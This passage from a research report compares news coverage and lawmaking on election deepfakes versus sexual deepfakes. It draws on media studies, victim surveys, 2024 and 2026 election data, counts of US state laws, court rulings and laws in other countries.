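| Disinformation | 85 (36.8%) | 60 (40.3%) |
| General | 51 (22.1%) | 44 (29.5%) |
| Entertainment | 54 (23.4%) | 12 (8.1%) |
| Pornography | 22 (9.5%) | 12 (8.1%) |
| Crime | 19 (8.2%) | 21 (14.1%) |
| All articles | 231 | 149 |

Over the whole period, about 38 percent of the articles were mainly about disinformation and 8.9 percent about pornography. (The study's text gives 38.4 percent for disinformation and its chart gives 38.2, which the yearly figures support.) There were 3.9 articles on disinformation for each one on pornography up to 2022, and 5 in 2023. This change means little, because three or four more articles on pornography in 2023 would have kept the ratio the same. Up to 2022, these outlets also published more than twice as many articles about deepfakes in entertainment as about pornographic ones.

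The disinformation category covers more than elections, so election deepfakes got more coverage than sexual ones only if at least 35 of the category's 145 articles (24 percent) were about them. That seems likely, but Vogler and Rauchfleisch do not count the articles about voting separately.

The pornography category may be too narrow, since an article about a prosecution for a forged nude could have been counted under crime. Even if every crime article was about sexual deepfakes, the two categories together would have 74 articles, about half as many as the disinformation category. The search word is a bigger problem, because the sample would miss a story about "fake nudes" or an "undressing app" that never used the word "deepfake". Reporters probably use such wording more in stories about abuse than in stories about politics.

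The figures are also relevant to Hilgartner and Bosk's theory that problems compete for limited space. Between 2018 and 2022, the outlets averaged about 17 articles a year on disinformation and between four and five on pornography. In 2023 they published 60 on disinformation and 12 on pornography. That both increased together suggests they took space from other subjects rather than from each other. Yearly totals are too coarse to show whether sexual deepfakes disappear from the news in the weeks before an election.

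The ratio of five to one is a poor guide to 2026, because there are signs that the balance has shifted since 2023. *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation*, from CIVICUS, a global alliance of civil society groups, notes a marked decline in news coverage during the 2025 elections. In early 2026, Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, produced sexualised images of women on request, which caused international alarm. Newer counts don't update the comparison. *Artificial intelligence, deepfakes, and wars* (2026) covers 308 articles from 19 newspapers, each from a different country, but only on deepfakes in the war between Russia and Ukraine.

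### How journalists described the danger

Wahl-Jorgensen and Carlson (2021), in *Conjecturing fearful futures*, studied the early coverage in more depth. They collected English-language stories from January 2018 to July 2019 that had at least 500 words and used the term "deepfake" at least three times. Removing duplicates and irrelevant items left 387 stories, 58 percent of them from American outlets.

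Most of the stories described worst-case scenarios, often in great detail. The *Washington Post* suggested that a fake video could start riots or swing elections, and *The Times* of London imagined a forged recording of Donald Trump ordering a nuclear strike on North Korea. Wahl-Jorgensen and Carlson call this "conjectured specificity", meaning a precise description of something that has not happened. Real political deepfakes were so rare that several news organisations made their own examples. The Australian broadcaster ABC forged a video of the country's prime minister, Malcolm Turnbull, and the *Mail on Sunday* made one in which the actress Emma Thompson promoted Brexit.

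Nobody had to invent examples of pornographic deepfakes, since thousands were already online. According to Wahl-Jorgensen and Carlson, coverage began with them in early 2018, when reporters discovered the Reddit forum. It soon turned to politics, after the fake Obama video, and returned to pornography in late June 2019 because of DeepNude, an app that turned photographs of clothed women into nudes. Sexual deepfakes thus made news when a new tool appeared, which fits Birkland's emphasis on sudden events better than a steady interest in victims.

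Wahl-Jorgensen and Carlson noted that sexual abuse was a concern in many of the stories, but set it aside because they were studying the consequences of deepfakes for democracy and journalism. Their study therefore doesn't show how much coverage sexual abuse received.

Two other studies did include it. Gosse and Burkell's (2020) discourse analysis found that the news described deepfakes as a problem in four ways, with unequal emphasis: they were too easy to make and distribute, they created false beliefs, they undermined the political process, and they were a form of non-consensual sexual content. Yadlin-Segal and Oppenheim (2021), in *Whose dystopia is it anyway?*, read coverage from around the world and found that journalists wrote about the abuse and harassment of women as well as threats to a shared sense of reality. Mahr (2026), in *Sexualized deepfakes as a socio-technical continuation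 of gendered power*, cites both studies for the view that news coverage often put misinformation and democracy ahead of sexual abuse, which agrees with the Swiss numbers. Both studies are interpretive readings, so they don't measure how large the difference was, but they do rule out the stronger claim that the press ignored the abuse.

Wahl-Jorgensen and Carlson also offer a reason for the emphasis on politics that is missing from the general theories of attention. A forged speech threatens the credibility of news, and a story about it lets journalists present their fact-checking as part of the remedy. A forged nude of a private person gives them less opportunity to defend their profession. Alarming forecasts also raised the professional profiles of the computer scientists whom journalists quoted.

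### Sexual deepfakes and the people in them

Writers most often contrast this coverage with Ajder and colleagues' finding that 96 percent of deepfake videos were pornographic. They counted 14,678 videos for the security firm Deeptrace, of which fewer than 600 were not pornographic. The total had almost doubled in seven months, according to the news report *Porn, politics are key targets in 'deepfakes'*, and four websites devoted to deepfake pornography had received more than 134 million views. In 2023 Security Hero, which Mahr describes as a tech blog, counted 95,820 videos on channels and websites connected with deepfakes and put the pornographic share at 98 percent.

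Both counts cover only videos that researchers could find in public. They leave out sound recordings, anything sent privately, and still images, which are what undressing apps produce. The counts also depend on where researchers searched. Specialist websites gather thousands of pornographic deepfakes in one place, whereas fakes of politicians are scattered among millions of ordinary posts and are much easier to miss.

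Performers also dominate the counts. Carleton University's *Addressing deepfake porn laws* reports that 94 percent of the women in deepfake pornography videos work in entertainment. In Deeptrace's data, most of the ten people who appeared most often were Western actresses, followed by South Korean pop singers. Suppose one actress appears in 500 public videos, while 500 students each appear in one forged photograph on their classmates' phones. A count of public videos would total 500 and include none of the students.

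Deepfake tools now target ordinary people as well as celebrities. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) identified almost 35,000 downloadable models, most of them on the sharing site Civitai, that adapt an image generator to produce pictures of a particular person. Users had downloaded them nearly 15 million times since November 2022. Of more than 2,000 models that the researchers examined closely, 96 percent depicted women, some of them Instagram users with no significant following. (Deeptrace's figure, also 96 percent by coincidence, was a share of videos.) A download may lead to thousands of images or none, and not all of those images will be sexual, so these figures are better evidence of how easy the abuse has become than of how much of it occurs.

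Surveys come closer to counting victims. In *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (2024), Umbach and colleagues questioned more than 16,000 people in ten countries. Of these, 2.2 percent said they had been victims, and 1.8 percent admitted committing such abuse. In a country with 50 million adults, 2.2 percent would be 1.1 million people.

The percentage is so small that if one respondent in a hundred misread the question or answered carelessly, that alone could account for almost half of the reported victims. The true figure could also be higher, because people who don't know that an image of them exists cannot report it. Surveys are also difficult to compare. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) lists at least seven terms that researchers use for this material, some covering "intimate" images and others only "explicit" ones, so a forged picture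 of a woman in underwear may count under some terms but not others.

The evidence about children is more indirect. The *International AI Safety Report* cites a British survey in which 17 percent of the adults who had recently seen sexual deepfakes thought some of the images showed minors. The survey measured what viewers believed they saw, so it can't be used to estimate how many children were depicted.

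In studies summarised by Mahr, people whose intimate images had circulated, whether real or forged, reported anxiety, depression, symptoms of post-traumatic stress and a sense of violation like that of sexual assault. Abusers also use forged images against their partners, according to the *International AI Safety Report*. Showing that an image is fake may not help the victim much. Few people believed the forged pornographic video of the Indian journalist Rana Ayyub that circulated in 2018, but she received a torrent of abuse and rape threats because of it.

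Many of these studies mix deepfakes with leaked photographs, and people who were badly hurt may be more willing to be interviewed. The studies show that the harm can be grave, but not that it is grave for all of the 2.2 percent. According to Carleton University, some commentators want to delay new laws until there is more research on how deepfakes affect the people in them. The uncertainty about the average harm gives that position some support, but victims' accounts are consistent enough for legislators to know, without an average, that there is harm to prevent.

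### Election deepfakes in 2024

Nearly half the world's population lived in countries with a national election in 2023 or 2024. Commentators predicted that generative AI, which produces text, images and sound, would do serious harm to these elections. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) collected such forecasts, including one of "tech-enabled Armageddon", and compared them with what happened. They concluded that generative AI had much less influence than predicted, and that older factors such as politicians' willingness to lie mattered far more.

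Counts from the 2024 elections suggest that deceptive AI content was uncommon. The International Panel on the Information Environment, a scientific body, found 215 cases in the 50 countries that held competitive national elections that year, according to CIVICUS. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1 percent of the misinformation that fact-checkers identified on its platforms. Such counts also include some harmless material. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* examined uses of AI in that year's elections around the world and found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78.

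Teams counting deepfakes in the US campaign reached very different totals. The international panel counted 30 incidents. Postiglione, Gortner and colleagues (2026), in *A Nonpartisan Study of Deepfake Activity and Engagement*, collected 231 separate deepfakes from May to December 2024. They found 414 items through an existing research database, fact-checkers and news alerts for the word "deepfake", then dropped those that were no longer online, fell outside the period or did not come from a major social media platform. Trump appeared in 48 percent of the rest and Kamala Harris in 34 percent.

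Only 38 of the 231 were videos, so a video-only count like Deeptrace's would have missed five out of six. This is another reason not to read the 96 percent as the share of all deepfakes that are sexual.

The typical day in this period had no new deepfakes, while six days in mid-August accounted for 149, almost two thirds of the total. Postiglione and colleagues conclude that surges tend to come shortly before major campaign events, in this case the Democratic convention. That conclusion depends heavily on a single episode, because so much of the data comes from one week. Another possible cause of the August surge is that X gave its paying users a lightly restricted image generator on 13 August.

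The number of deepfakes can overstate how much deception they cause. In *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes*, Wack, Walker and colleagues (2025) classified 70 deepfakes about the 2024 US election by whether they were realistic and whether they flattered or attacked their subject. The deepfakes came from the Political Deepfakes Incidents Database at Purdue University, which Postiglione and colleagues also used. Only 11.6 percent, about eight items, were realistic attacks, the kind people usually fear. Another 10.1 percent were realistic and flattering, and 78.3 percent were plainly unrealistic, such as pictures of a candidate as a superhero or a film villain. Wack and colleagues add that an unrealistic image can still affect how people feel about a politician.

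Researchers find many of the items in these databases through journalists and fact-checkers, which weakens any comparison with news coverage. A fake that nobody reported is likely to be missing, and more press interest in election deepfakes produces a longer list of them. The databases are most likely to miss convincing fakes sent privately from phone to phone within one community.

Simon and Altay's broader argument that deepfakes have little impact does not depend on finding every fake. They argue that voters are hard to persuade by any method, citing an analysis of 40 field experiments on American campaign contact and advertising that estimated an average effect of zero on candidate choice in general elections. False material was already plentiful and easy to make, since anyone could write a lie or put a real photograph in a misleading context. The people who consume most of it already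 hold the views it supports, and more realistic forgeries do not increase their demand for it.

The security expert Bruce Schneier said in PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* that AI had not driven the spread of two of the largest rumours of the 2024 campaign, the invented story about migrants eating pets and the falsehoods about hurricane relief. In the British survey *Behind the Deepfake*, 5.7 percent of respondents recalled seeing any of a selection of prominent political deepfakes, while more than 90 percent worried that deepfakes would manipulate public opinion.

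In experiments, well-made deepfakes have misled some viewers and damaged politicians' reputations. Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025), in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, made deepfakes with a professional actor and found that people believed them about as often as the same sort of falsehood in text or audio. Dan (2025), in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, tested 2,085 people and found that fake videos implying a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal substantially damaged a politician's reputation, while text-only fakes did not. These results don't directly contradict each other, because the first study measured belief and the second measured reputation. Both studies showed the fake to everyone in the test group, whereas most voters in a real campaign would never see it.

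Simon and Altay's case is strong against the prediction of a general flood of deepfakes. It is weaker against the possibility of one exceptional forgery, because an average effect of zero across ordinary campaign messages is little evidence about a rare message that is nothing like them. Nobody has measured how many votes any particular deepfake changed in 2024.

### Paid AI advertising in the 2026 midterms

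Much of the 2024 material consisted of jokes and fan art, but before the American midterm elections of November 2026, campaigns and their allies paid to broadcast AI fakes of their opponents. By mid-October the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found more than 220 ads with AI-generated material, most of which did not disclose this to viewers, according to Raw Story's *GOP goes wild on deep fake campaign ads* (2026). The *New York Times* put the value of such advertising at $137 million, according to Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026). Republican campaigns and groups produced more than 80 percent of the ads and used AI to place opponents next to divisive Democrats such as Hillary Clinton.

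These counts include ads with any AI-generated material, so some may not be deepfakes. Still, journalists covering the subject that autumn could now report real cases instead of hypothetical ones. Solender (2026), in *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true*, described ads featuring defaced Bibles and a board game with a "Death to America" card. The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026) warned of danger to the vote. Dale Leal (2026), in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*, noted that no federal rule governed the use of AI in political ads.

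After the vote, Javaid (2026) reported in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that the ads had not changed how people voted. James Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates in the country, won the Senate race in Texas, and Republicans lost heavily up and down the ballot.

Election results alone can't establish that the ads had no effect. Talarico might have won by more without them, and a party may turn to harsher ads because it is already losing. A proper test would show the ads in some randomly chosen areas and not in others. The midterms are evidence against the idea that realistic, well-funded fakes reliably decide elections. They are weaker evidence about an anonymous forgery released the night before a vote, because the sponsors of a television ad are usually known and opponents have time to answer it.

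### A defence of the press

Journalists can reasonably defend covering election deepfakes more than sexual ones. Sexual deepfakes harm many people, one case at a time. Most election deepfakes have no effect, but one that changed a close national result would affect everyone in the country for years. A newsroom that based its coverage only on past harm would not report on that danger until a deepfake had already changed an election.

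A well-timed fake could matter in ways that studies of average persuasion miss. Brookings' *The impact of generative AI in a global election year* points to last-minute fakes that discourage people from voting or show an invented event that is hard to disprove. If a candidate would otherwise win by 10,000 votes, a fake can reverse the result by switching just over 5,000 votes or keeping just over 10,000 of that candidate's supporters at home.

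How much coverage this justifies depends on quantities that nobody knows. Suppose that in a country of 50 million adults, sexual deepfakes hurt 100,000 people in an election year, and election deepfakes have a one-in-a-thousand chance of changing the national result. The expected harms are equal if a changed result is as bad as 100 million cases of sexual deepfake abuse, or two for every adult. Few people would believe it is that bad. If the chance is one in a hundred, a changed result need only be as bad as 10 million cases, or one for every five adults, and more people might believe that.

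None of the available counts provides these numbers. The Swiss study shows what eleven outlets wrote about up to 2023, and the 2024 databases make it hard to argue that convincing forgeries overwhelmed that year's campaigns, but neither source shows whether the coverage was out of proportion to the harm.

A second argument in defence of the press is that its warnings may have worked. CIVICUS describes the preparation for 2024 as unprecedented. Platforms wrote new rules and labelled AI content, governments passed laws, and civil society groups taught voters what to look for. If these measures prevented serious deception, the journalists who raised the alarm deserve some of the credit. Dan's experiment gives this idea some support, because journalistic fact-checks reduced the damage from the fake scandal videos.

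CIVICUS does not present preparation as a definitive explanation for the quiet year. Its survey of platforms found uneven enforcement, including at X, which had cut its safety staff. If Simon and Altay are right that demand limits the effect of false material, the year would have been quiet with or without the warnings. Comparing well-prepared platforms with badly prepared ones might help distinguish the two explanations, but only Meta has published anything about how well its measures worked, and it released little.

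Election deepfakes can also do harm without deceiving anyone, by giving people a reason to reject real photographs and recordings. The Atlantic Council (2024) recounts a viral claim during the 2024 campaign that real photographs of a crowd at a Harris event were AI fakes, although thousands of people had been there. Researchers call the advantage that a dishonest politician can gain from such doubt the "liar's dividend". A database of deepfakes cannot capture this harm, because the material being rejected is real.

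Simon and Altay accept that this risk exists but think AI adds only a little to it, because politicians have always denied embarrassing evidence and their supporters have often believed them. They also warn that alarmist talk about AI could itself reduce trust in democracy. The liar's dividend is therefore an awkward defence for some of the coverage, which can make the problem worse. In 2018 the *Washington Post* told its readers that video no longer guaranteed reliability, and a politician can more easily dismiss a genuine recording if the audience believes this. Reporting that establishes whether a particular recording is real avoids the problem better than general warnings do.

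None of these arguments for covering election deepfakes heavily is a reason to cover sexual ones lightly. The Swiss outlets increased their coverage of both in the same year. Reporters have reason to hold back in individual cases, since naming a website can send it visitors and naming a victim can lead more people to search for the images. But they can investigate the companies that sell the tools, or how the police respond to complaints, without naming either.

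## Counts of bills and laws on the two kinds of deepfake

Early news coverage of deepfakes emphasised elections, but legislation did not. The American states are the best place to see this, because fifty legislatures faced both kinds of deepfake at the same time and several organisations counted their bills and laws.

### State laws year by year

No single tracker covers the whole period well. For the years to 2023, the dates of laws on sexual deepfakes come from *States Address the Alarming Proliferation of Nonconsensual Sexual Deepfakes* by MultiState, a firm that monitors state legislation. The dates of laws on political deepfakes come from the *Tracker* of election deepfake bills kept by Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group. From June 2024, Ballotpedia counts both kinds in Yanora (2024), *Ballotpedia launches Artificial Intelligence Deepfake Legislation Tracker*, the *State of Deepfake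 Legislation 2025 Mid-Year Report* (2025), and Ryan (2026), *49 states have passed at least one deepfake law since 2019*. All the figures for sexual deepfakes include laws about images of children.

| Date | States with a law on sexual deepfakes | States with a law on election deepfakes |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2019 | 2 | 2 |
| End of 2020 | 2 | 2 |
| End of 2021 | 4 | 2 |
| End of 2022 | 4 | 2 |
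| End of 2023 | 9 | 5 |
| June 2024 | 29 | 17 |
| January 2025 | 32 | 21 |
| July 2025 | 45 | 28 |
| January 2026 | 46 | 28 |
| July 2026 | 48 | 33 |

The number of states with election deepfake laws never exceeded the number with sexual deepfake laws on any of these dates. In 2019 and 2020, two states had laws on sexual deepfakes (Virginia and California) and two had laws on political ones (Texas and California). Hawaii and Georgia then passed sexual deepfake laws in 2021. *With Lull in Deepfake Legislation, Questions Loom Large as Ever* (2021) counted five states with a law of either kind that November, which matches the two lists combined.

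The election column is more reliable, because Public Citizen's dated list matches Ballotpedia's totals at every date from June 2024 onwards. In the intimate deepfake column, part of the jump in early 2024 comes from the change of tracker. Public Citizen counted only 23 states with intimate deepfake laws when it began tracking them in 2024, while Ballotpedia counted 29 that June.

Election deepfake laws came closest to matching sexual deepfake laws in number in 2024, a presidential election year. Public Citizen lists 23 election laws passed that year, nearly four times as many as in the previous five years together. MultiState's *State Laws on Nonconsensual Explicit Deepfakes* (2026) counts 29 laws on sexual deepfakes for the same year. The gap then widened sharply. Of the 64 deepfake laws that states enacted in 2025 by 10 July, 42 concerned sexual deepfakes and 8 political ones. This ratio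 of about five to one is the reverse of that in the Swiss news coverage of 2023, though the countries and years differ.

Election deepfake laws have led sexual deepfake laws on one measure, the number of states passing their first law of each kind. Between June 2024 and January 2025, four states passed their first election deepfake law and three passed their first sexual deepfake law. Between January and July 2026, the figures were five and two. Both periods fell in national election years, which probably contributed to the lead. But by January 2026 only four states still lacked a sexual deepfake law, so few could pass a first one.

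Lawmaking on deepfakes as a whole came in a burst, which weakly supports Baumgartner and Jones's theory. Legislatures introduced an average of 28 deepfake bills a year from 2019 to 2023, according to Yanora, and 294 in the first half of 2024. Ballotpedia counted 174 enacted laws by July 2025, 82 percent of them from 2024 or 2025, so only about 31 were enacted from 2019 to 2023. The pace has since levelled off, with 58 new laws in 2026 by late July, compared with 64 by the same point in 2025.

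Congress, too, has acted only on sexual deepfakes. *The Federal and State Legislative Landscape on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Hooshidary and Kuckuk, 2024), a National Conference of State Legislatures paper, listed seven federal bills introduced since 2023 on AI in elections. None had become law by May 2025, when Public Citizen complained in *25 States Enact Laws to Regulate Election Deepfakes* that Congress had failed to act. The Take It Down Act, on intimate images, became law that month.

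In mid-2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. A proposed amendment, later withdrawn, would have exempted general laws on subjects such as child sexual abuse material and a person's likeness. It did not name elections, which is another hint of priorities. The Senate removed the whole ban by 99 votes to 1.

### Why trackers disagree

CAID's *Deepfakes and the Law* appears to contradict this. It reports, from a database of AI bills as of April 2026, about 130 state bills on election deepfakes and about 40 on non-consensual intimate images. These are bills introduced, not laws passed, and CAID sorted them by words in their titles.

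Sorting bills by title identifies those on election deepfakes more reliably than those on sexual deepfakes. A bill on campaign deepfakes will usually have "election" or "political" in its title, but a bill on sexual deepfakes often amends an older offence, and its title may mention only crimes, privacy or the criminal code. The database also includes only bills that contain certain AI keywords, so it can miss one that adds "digitally altered" images to an existing law. CAID found more than 400 deepfake bills in total, so its two categories together cover fewer than half of them.

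CAID's figures also warrant caution because they conflict with other trackers' data. CAID reports no deepfake bills in Indiana, Maine or Michigan, but Public Citizen lists an enacted election deepfake law in each. CAID's yearly series, which covers only states whose sessions follow the calendar year, falls from 59 bills in 2023 to 42 in 2024, but Ballotpedia recorded a tenfold increase in 2024.

CAID also incorrectly says that the DEFIANCE Act, a federal bill to let victims of sexual deepfakes sue, became law in 2024. In a law review note, Rosen (2025) describes federal legislation on these images as elusive until the Take It Down Act, and points out that even this Act gave victims no right to sue.

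Public Citizen's two lists allow a better comparison of bills introduced, because the same organisation compiled both by subject. Its *Tracker* of intimate deepfake bills has about 270 entries up to October 2025, and its election tracker has about 190 up to June 2026. Sexual deepfakes are therefore the subject of more bills as well as more laws, even though their list ends eight months earlier. The lists include some duplicates and bills that legislators later merged, but far too few to explain the difference between 270 entries and CAID's 40.

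Careful counts differ too, often because they cover different things. *Criminalizing Deepfakes* (Fichtner and Strader, 2026) identified 89 pieces of legislation in 41 states from January 2018 to 19 May 2025. Ballotpedia's total less than two months later was almost twice as large. The paper counted only criminal law, whereas Ballotpedia also includes laws that regulate companies, commission studies or let victims sue.

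Ugwuoke and Sanfilippo found that most of the 319 state bills they examined from 2019 to 2024 dealt with political or sexually explicit content. Yanora's figures imply about 430 bills of all kinds by June 2024. Definitions explain some of this difference. For example, California's definition of "materially deceptive media" does not mention technology, according to Hooshidary and Kuckuk, so it may cover misleading material made without AI.

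Even one organisation's numbers can conflict. MultiState gave three totals for deepfake laws enacted in 2025: 65 in *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025), 67 in *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025* (2025) and 68 in *Deepfake Legislation in 2025 Dominates State AI Bills Signed into Law* (2025). The last also gives 68 as the number of laws on sexual deepfakes alone, which cannot be right, because Public Citizen lists eight laws on election deepfakes from that year. Ballotpedia put the number of states with laws covering both children and adults at 33, then at 18 six months later, in January 2026.

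Some laws are counted in both categories. Minnesota's 2023 law covers both sexual and election deepfakes and appears in both of Public Citizen's lists. Some totals also include laws that no longer apply. Ballotpedia's count of 33 states with election deepfake laws includes Massachusetts, whose law expired in February 2025, and Hawaii, whose law a court struck down.

None of these discrepancies is large enough to put election laws ahead, but they make a difference of two or three laws between trackers, or from one year to the next, too small to be meaningful.

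### Old offences and free speech

States have largely dealt with sexual deepfakes by extending existing laws. Virginia did this in 2019 by adding deepfakes to its "revenge porn" law, and in 2023 Illinois added the term "digitally altered sexual image" to an existing law on private images. MultiState calls sexual deepfakes an easy target for state lawmakers.

Kingdon's theory implied that such ready-made proposals would pass more often, and Public Citizen's lists are consistent with this. Enacted bills make up about 35 percent of the entries on intimate deepfakes and 22 percent of those on election deepfakes. Some of the remaining bills are still pending, so these are not final success rates.

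Open opposition does not explain the weaker record of election bills in most legislatures. The R Street Institute, a think tank that opposes these laws, found that in 2024 they passed with more than 90 percent of the vote in 13 states. This fits Wilson's view that candidates readily support laws that protect candidates. The timing of the earliest laws also fits, since five states had acted before the fake Biden calls of January 2024. The other 28 acted afterwards, as Birkland's theory would predict, but most of them would have faced an election that year or soon after, which could also explain the timing.

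Some governors also objected to election deepfake bills. Louisiana's governor vetoed two in 2024, citing the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Virginia's governor vetoed two more in 2025. Louisiana later enacted an election deepfake law in June 2026.

The main difference has been in court. A state that restricts political speech because of its content usually has to show that its law serves a compelling purpose and limits as little speech as possible, a test called strict scrutiny.

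California's AB 2839 failed that test. It banned the knowing and malicious distribution of certain deceptive election material in the 120 days before an election and, in some cases, the 60 days after. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 17 September 2024, and Christopher Kohls, who makes political satire online, sued the same day. On 2 October Judge John Mendez blocked most of the law, writing that it "acts as a hammer instead of a scalpel", but he did not block a part about audio. The satirical site The Babylon Bee and the platforms X and Rumble also challenged the law, and the court joined their challenges to the case. Mendez made the block permanent on 29 August 2025. California appealed on 19 September, and Ryan mentioned the appeal in July 2026 without reporting a decision.

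A companion law, AB 2655, failed for a different reason. It required large platforms to block or label deceptive election material and to give users a way to report it. Mendez ruled in August 2025 that the law conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that shields online services from most liability for what their users post. He permanently barred California from enforcing AB 2655 against X and Rumble, and did not decide whether it also violated free speech rights.

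Many legislators have tried to reduce the legal risk by requiring labels instead of banning deepfakes. According to the R Street Institute's *Update on 2025 State Legislation to Regulate Election Deepfakes* (2025), 17 of the first 20 states with election deepfake laws required labels, while California, Minnesota and Texas chose bans. At that time, no federal court had blocked a labelling law.

Laws that require labels have since proved less safe from legal challenge than they looked. MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content* reports that by mid-2026 a court had also blocked Hawaii's law, which was not one of the three bans, on First Amendment grounds. Minnesota's ban was challenged in early 2025, but in July 2026 MultiState still listed it as one of four bans that apply even to labelled material, along with those of Maryland, Oregon and Texas. Most election laws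 remain in force, but few have faced a serious legal challenge.

Sexual deepfake laws can also face free-speech objections. In 1996 Congress banned computer-generated images that appeared to show a minor in a sexual act, and in 2002 the Supreme Court found parts of that law too broad. Congress replaced it in 2003 with a ban on images "indistinguishable from" those of a real minor. Laws on forged images of real, identifiable people are easier to defend because they protect a particular person from a recognisable injury.

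Schneider and Ingram's theory predicted that penalties would protect children before adults. The order of the deepfake laws is only weak evidence against it, because some states had banned computer-generated sexual images of children since the 1990s. By MultiState's dates, the deepfake laws of 2019 and 2021 were not limited to minors, and the first that it describes as specific to minors came from Louisiana and Texas in 2023. By October 2025, 44 of the 46 states with enacted laws on Public Citizen's list had at least one that covered everyone, and only Mississippi and West Virginia had laws for minors alone.

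### What the laws require

A state that adds three words to an old statute counts the same as one that gives websites a deadline for removing images. A state whose old statute was broad enough to cover forgeries may not be counted at all. The totals therefore show how many legislatures have updated their laws, but not how well those laws protect people.

Most sexual deepfake laws create or widen an offence, or let the victim sue. The early laws in California and Illinois let victims sue but carried no criminal penalties, while Texas, New York and Minnesota created offences in 2023. These changes can help victims a great deal, but only if the police investigate, or if the victim can identify the culprit and afford a lawyer.

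Laws that impose duties on companies are rarer and came later. Of the 64 deepfake laws that states enacted in 2025 by 10 July, Ballotpedia classed nine as regulating technology companies. A 2025 Texas law requires apps and websites that host sexual deepfakes to remove them within 72 hours of a request. Public Citizen's list of intimate deepfake laws has about 96 enacted entries, and Public Citizen labels only two, in California and Florida, as platform requirements. The Texas law is not one of the two, because Public Citizen describes it only as covering everyone.

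Penalties for individuals came first and duties for companies came years later, as Wilson predicted. But Public Citizen's list shows only two platform bills that clearly failed, both in Texas, and this scarcity of open defeats fits Bachrach and Baratz's account at least as well as Wilson's. That may change, because MultiState (2025) expected bills in 2026 to target AI companies, payment processors and hosting services.

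State laws that impose duties on platforms may also conflict with Section 230, as California's election law did. Sexual deepfake laws therefore have the greatest legal advantage when they punish individuals. Congress has more freedom because Section 230 is a federal statute, which it can override with a later one.

Election deepfake laws mostly rely on candidates to enforce them. In most of the states that Hooshidary and Kuckuk reviewed, a candidate can ask a court to stop a fake from spreading. About a third of the states had criminal penalties. Michigan's fine for a first violation was $500, New Mexico and Utah charged $1,000 for each violation, and Texas allowed up to a year in prison. Colorado's penalty can be 10 percent of the money spent promoting the deepfake. A well-funded campaign could treat these sums as an advertising expense.

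Montana's 2025 law goes further. A candidate can seek a court order, the state's election regulator can investigate complaints and impose fines, and repeat offenders face prosecution, with up to two years in prison after three violations. Such a law gives a public body enforcement duties, but the body still needs staff to carry them out.

Few legislatures have provided money. CAID found about 21 deepfake bills whose titles concerned budgets or funding, of which about one passed, and about 24 on studies, commissions or education, of which none passed. Title searches are unreliable, and a state can pay for enforcement through its ordinary police budget. Still, judging by these counts, legislators have been much more willing to create offences than to fund enforcement. Fichtner and Strader also conclude that states need more enforcement capacity.

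### Offences in other countries

Sexual deepfakes have prompted new offences well beyond the United States. *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill* (Bailie, 2026), a briefing for the Northern Ireland Assembly, compares the laws that protect adults.

| Jurisdiction | What is a crime | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Creating a sexual deepfake | 7 years |
| South Korea | Possessing, buying, saving or watching one | 3 years |
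| England and Wales | Creating one, or asking someone to create one, without consent | Limited to what a magistrates' court can impose |
| United States (federal) | Publishing one, or threatening to | 2 years |
| Canada | Distributing one, or in some cases threatening to | 10 years |
| Netherlands | Producing or possessing one | 1 year |
| Netherlands | Distributing one | 2 years |

The laws differ most in when the crime begins. Under the American federal law, a man who makes a fake nude of a colleague and keeps it on his phone commits no offence. In England and Wales, making it is an offence if she does not consent and he does not reasonably believe that she does. In South Korea, a friend who watches a sexual deepfake video can also be guilty.

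The European Union's directive on violence against women requires member states to criminalise sharing sexual deepfakes without consent, and threatening to share them, by June 2027. It does not require them to punish people who only make the images, but they may, and the Netherlands already does.

The maximum prison sentence for a deepfake offence may reflect a country's usual sentences more than its concern about deepfakes. Canada's maximum is ten years because it added deepfakes to an existing offence of distributing intimate images, much as American states did. Bailie notes that countries generally shape new offences to fit the rest of their criminal law.

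Bailie does not cover election deepfakes, so the comparison cannot show which kind these countries prioritize. Similar counts of laws on election deepfakes in countries without a First Amendment would help show how much of the American gap comes from constitutional limits and how much from legislators' priorities.

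## Case histories: what happened after the main deepfake scandals

Counts of laws show which kind of deepfake legislatures acted on, but not what prompted them to act. The order of events after each scandal is better evidence of that. January 2024 is especially useful to study because a fake of President Biden's voice and fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift happened to spread within days of each other.

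### The first bills and hearings

The first federal bill on deepfakes came before any notable deepfake in an American campaign. Senator Ben Sasse of Nebraska introduced the *Malicious Deep Fake Prohibition Act of 2018* on 21 December of that year. It would have punished people who made or knowingly distributed a deepfake to help commit another crime or civil wrong. The maximum sentence was two years in prison, or ten if the fake could be expected to facilitate violence or affect government proceedings, including elections. A forged sex video of a private person would usually have fallen under the two-year limit. According to Axios' *Lawmakers plunge into "deepfake" war* (2019), Sasse introduced the bill a day before a government shutdown, and it attracted little notice and expired at the end of the year.

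In late May 2019, a video of House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, slowed so that she seemed to slur her words, spread on Facebook. On 13 June, the House Intelligence Committee held what CNN (2019) called Congress's first hearing on deepfakes. In his opening statement, *National Security Challenges of Artificial Intelligence, Manipulated Media, and "Deepfakes"* (2019), the committee's chairman, Adam Schiff, acknowledged that the Pelosi video was a crude "cheap fake" made without AI, but treated its millions of views as a preview of what deepfakes could do. The video probably hastened the hearing rather than caused it, since Schiff's staff had begun seeking briefings from legal scholars by January.

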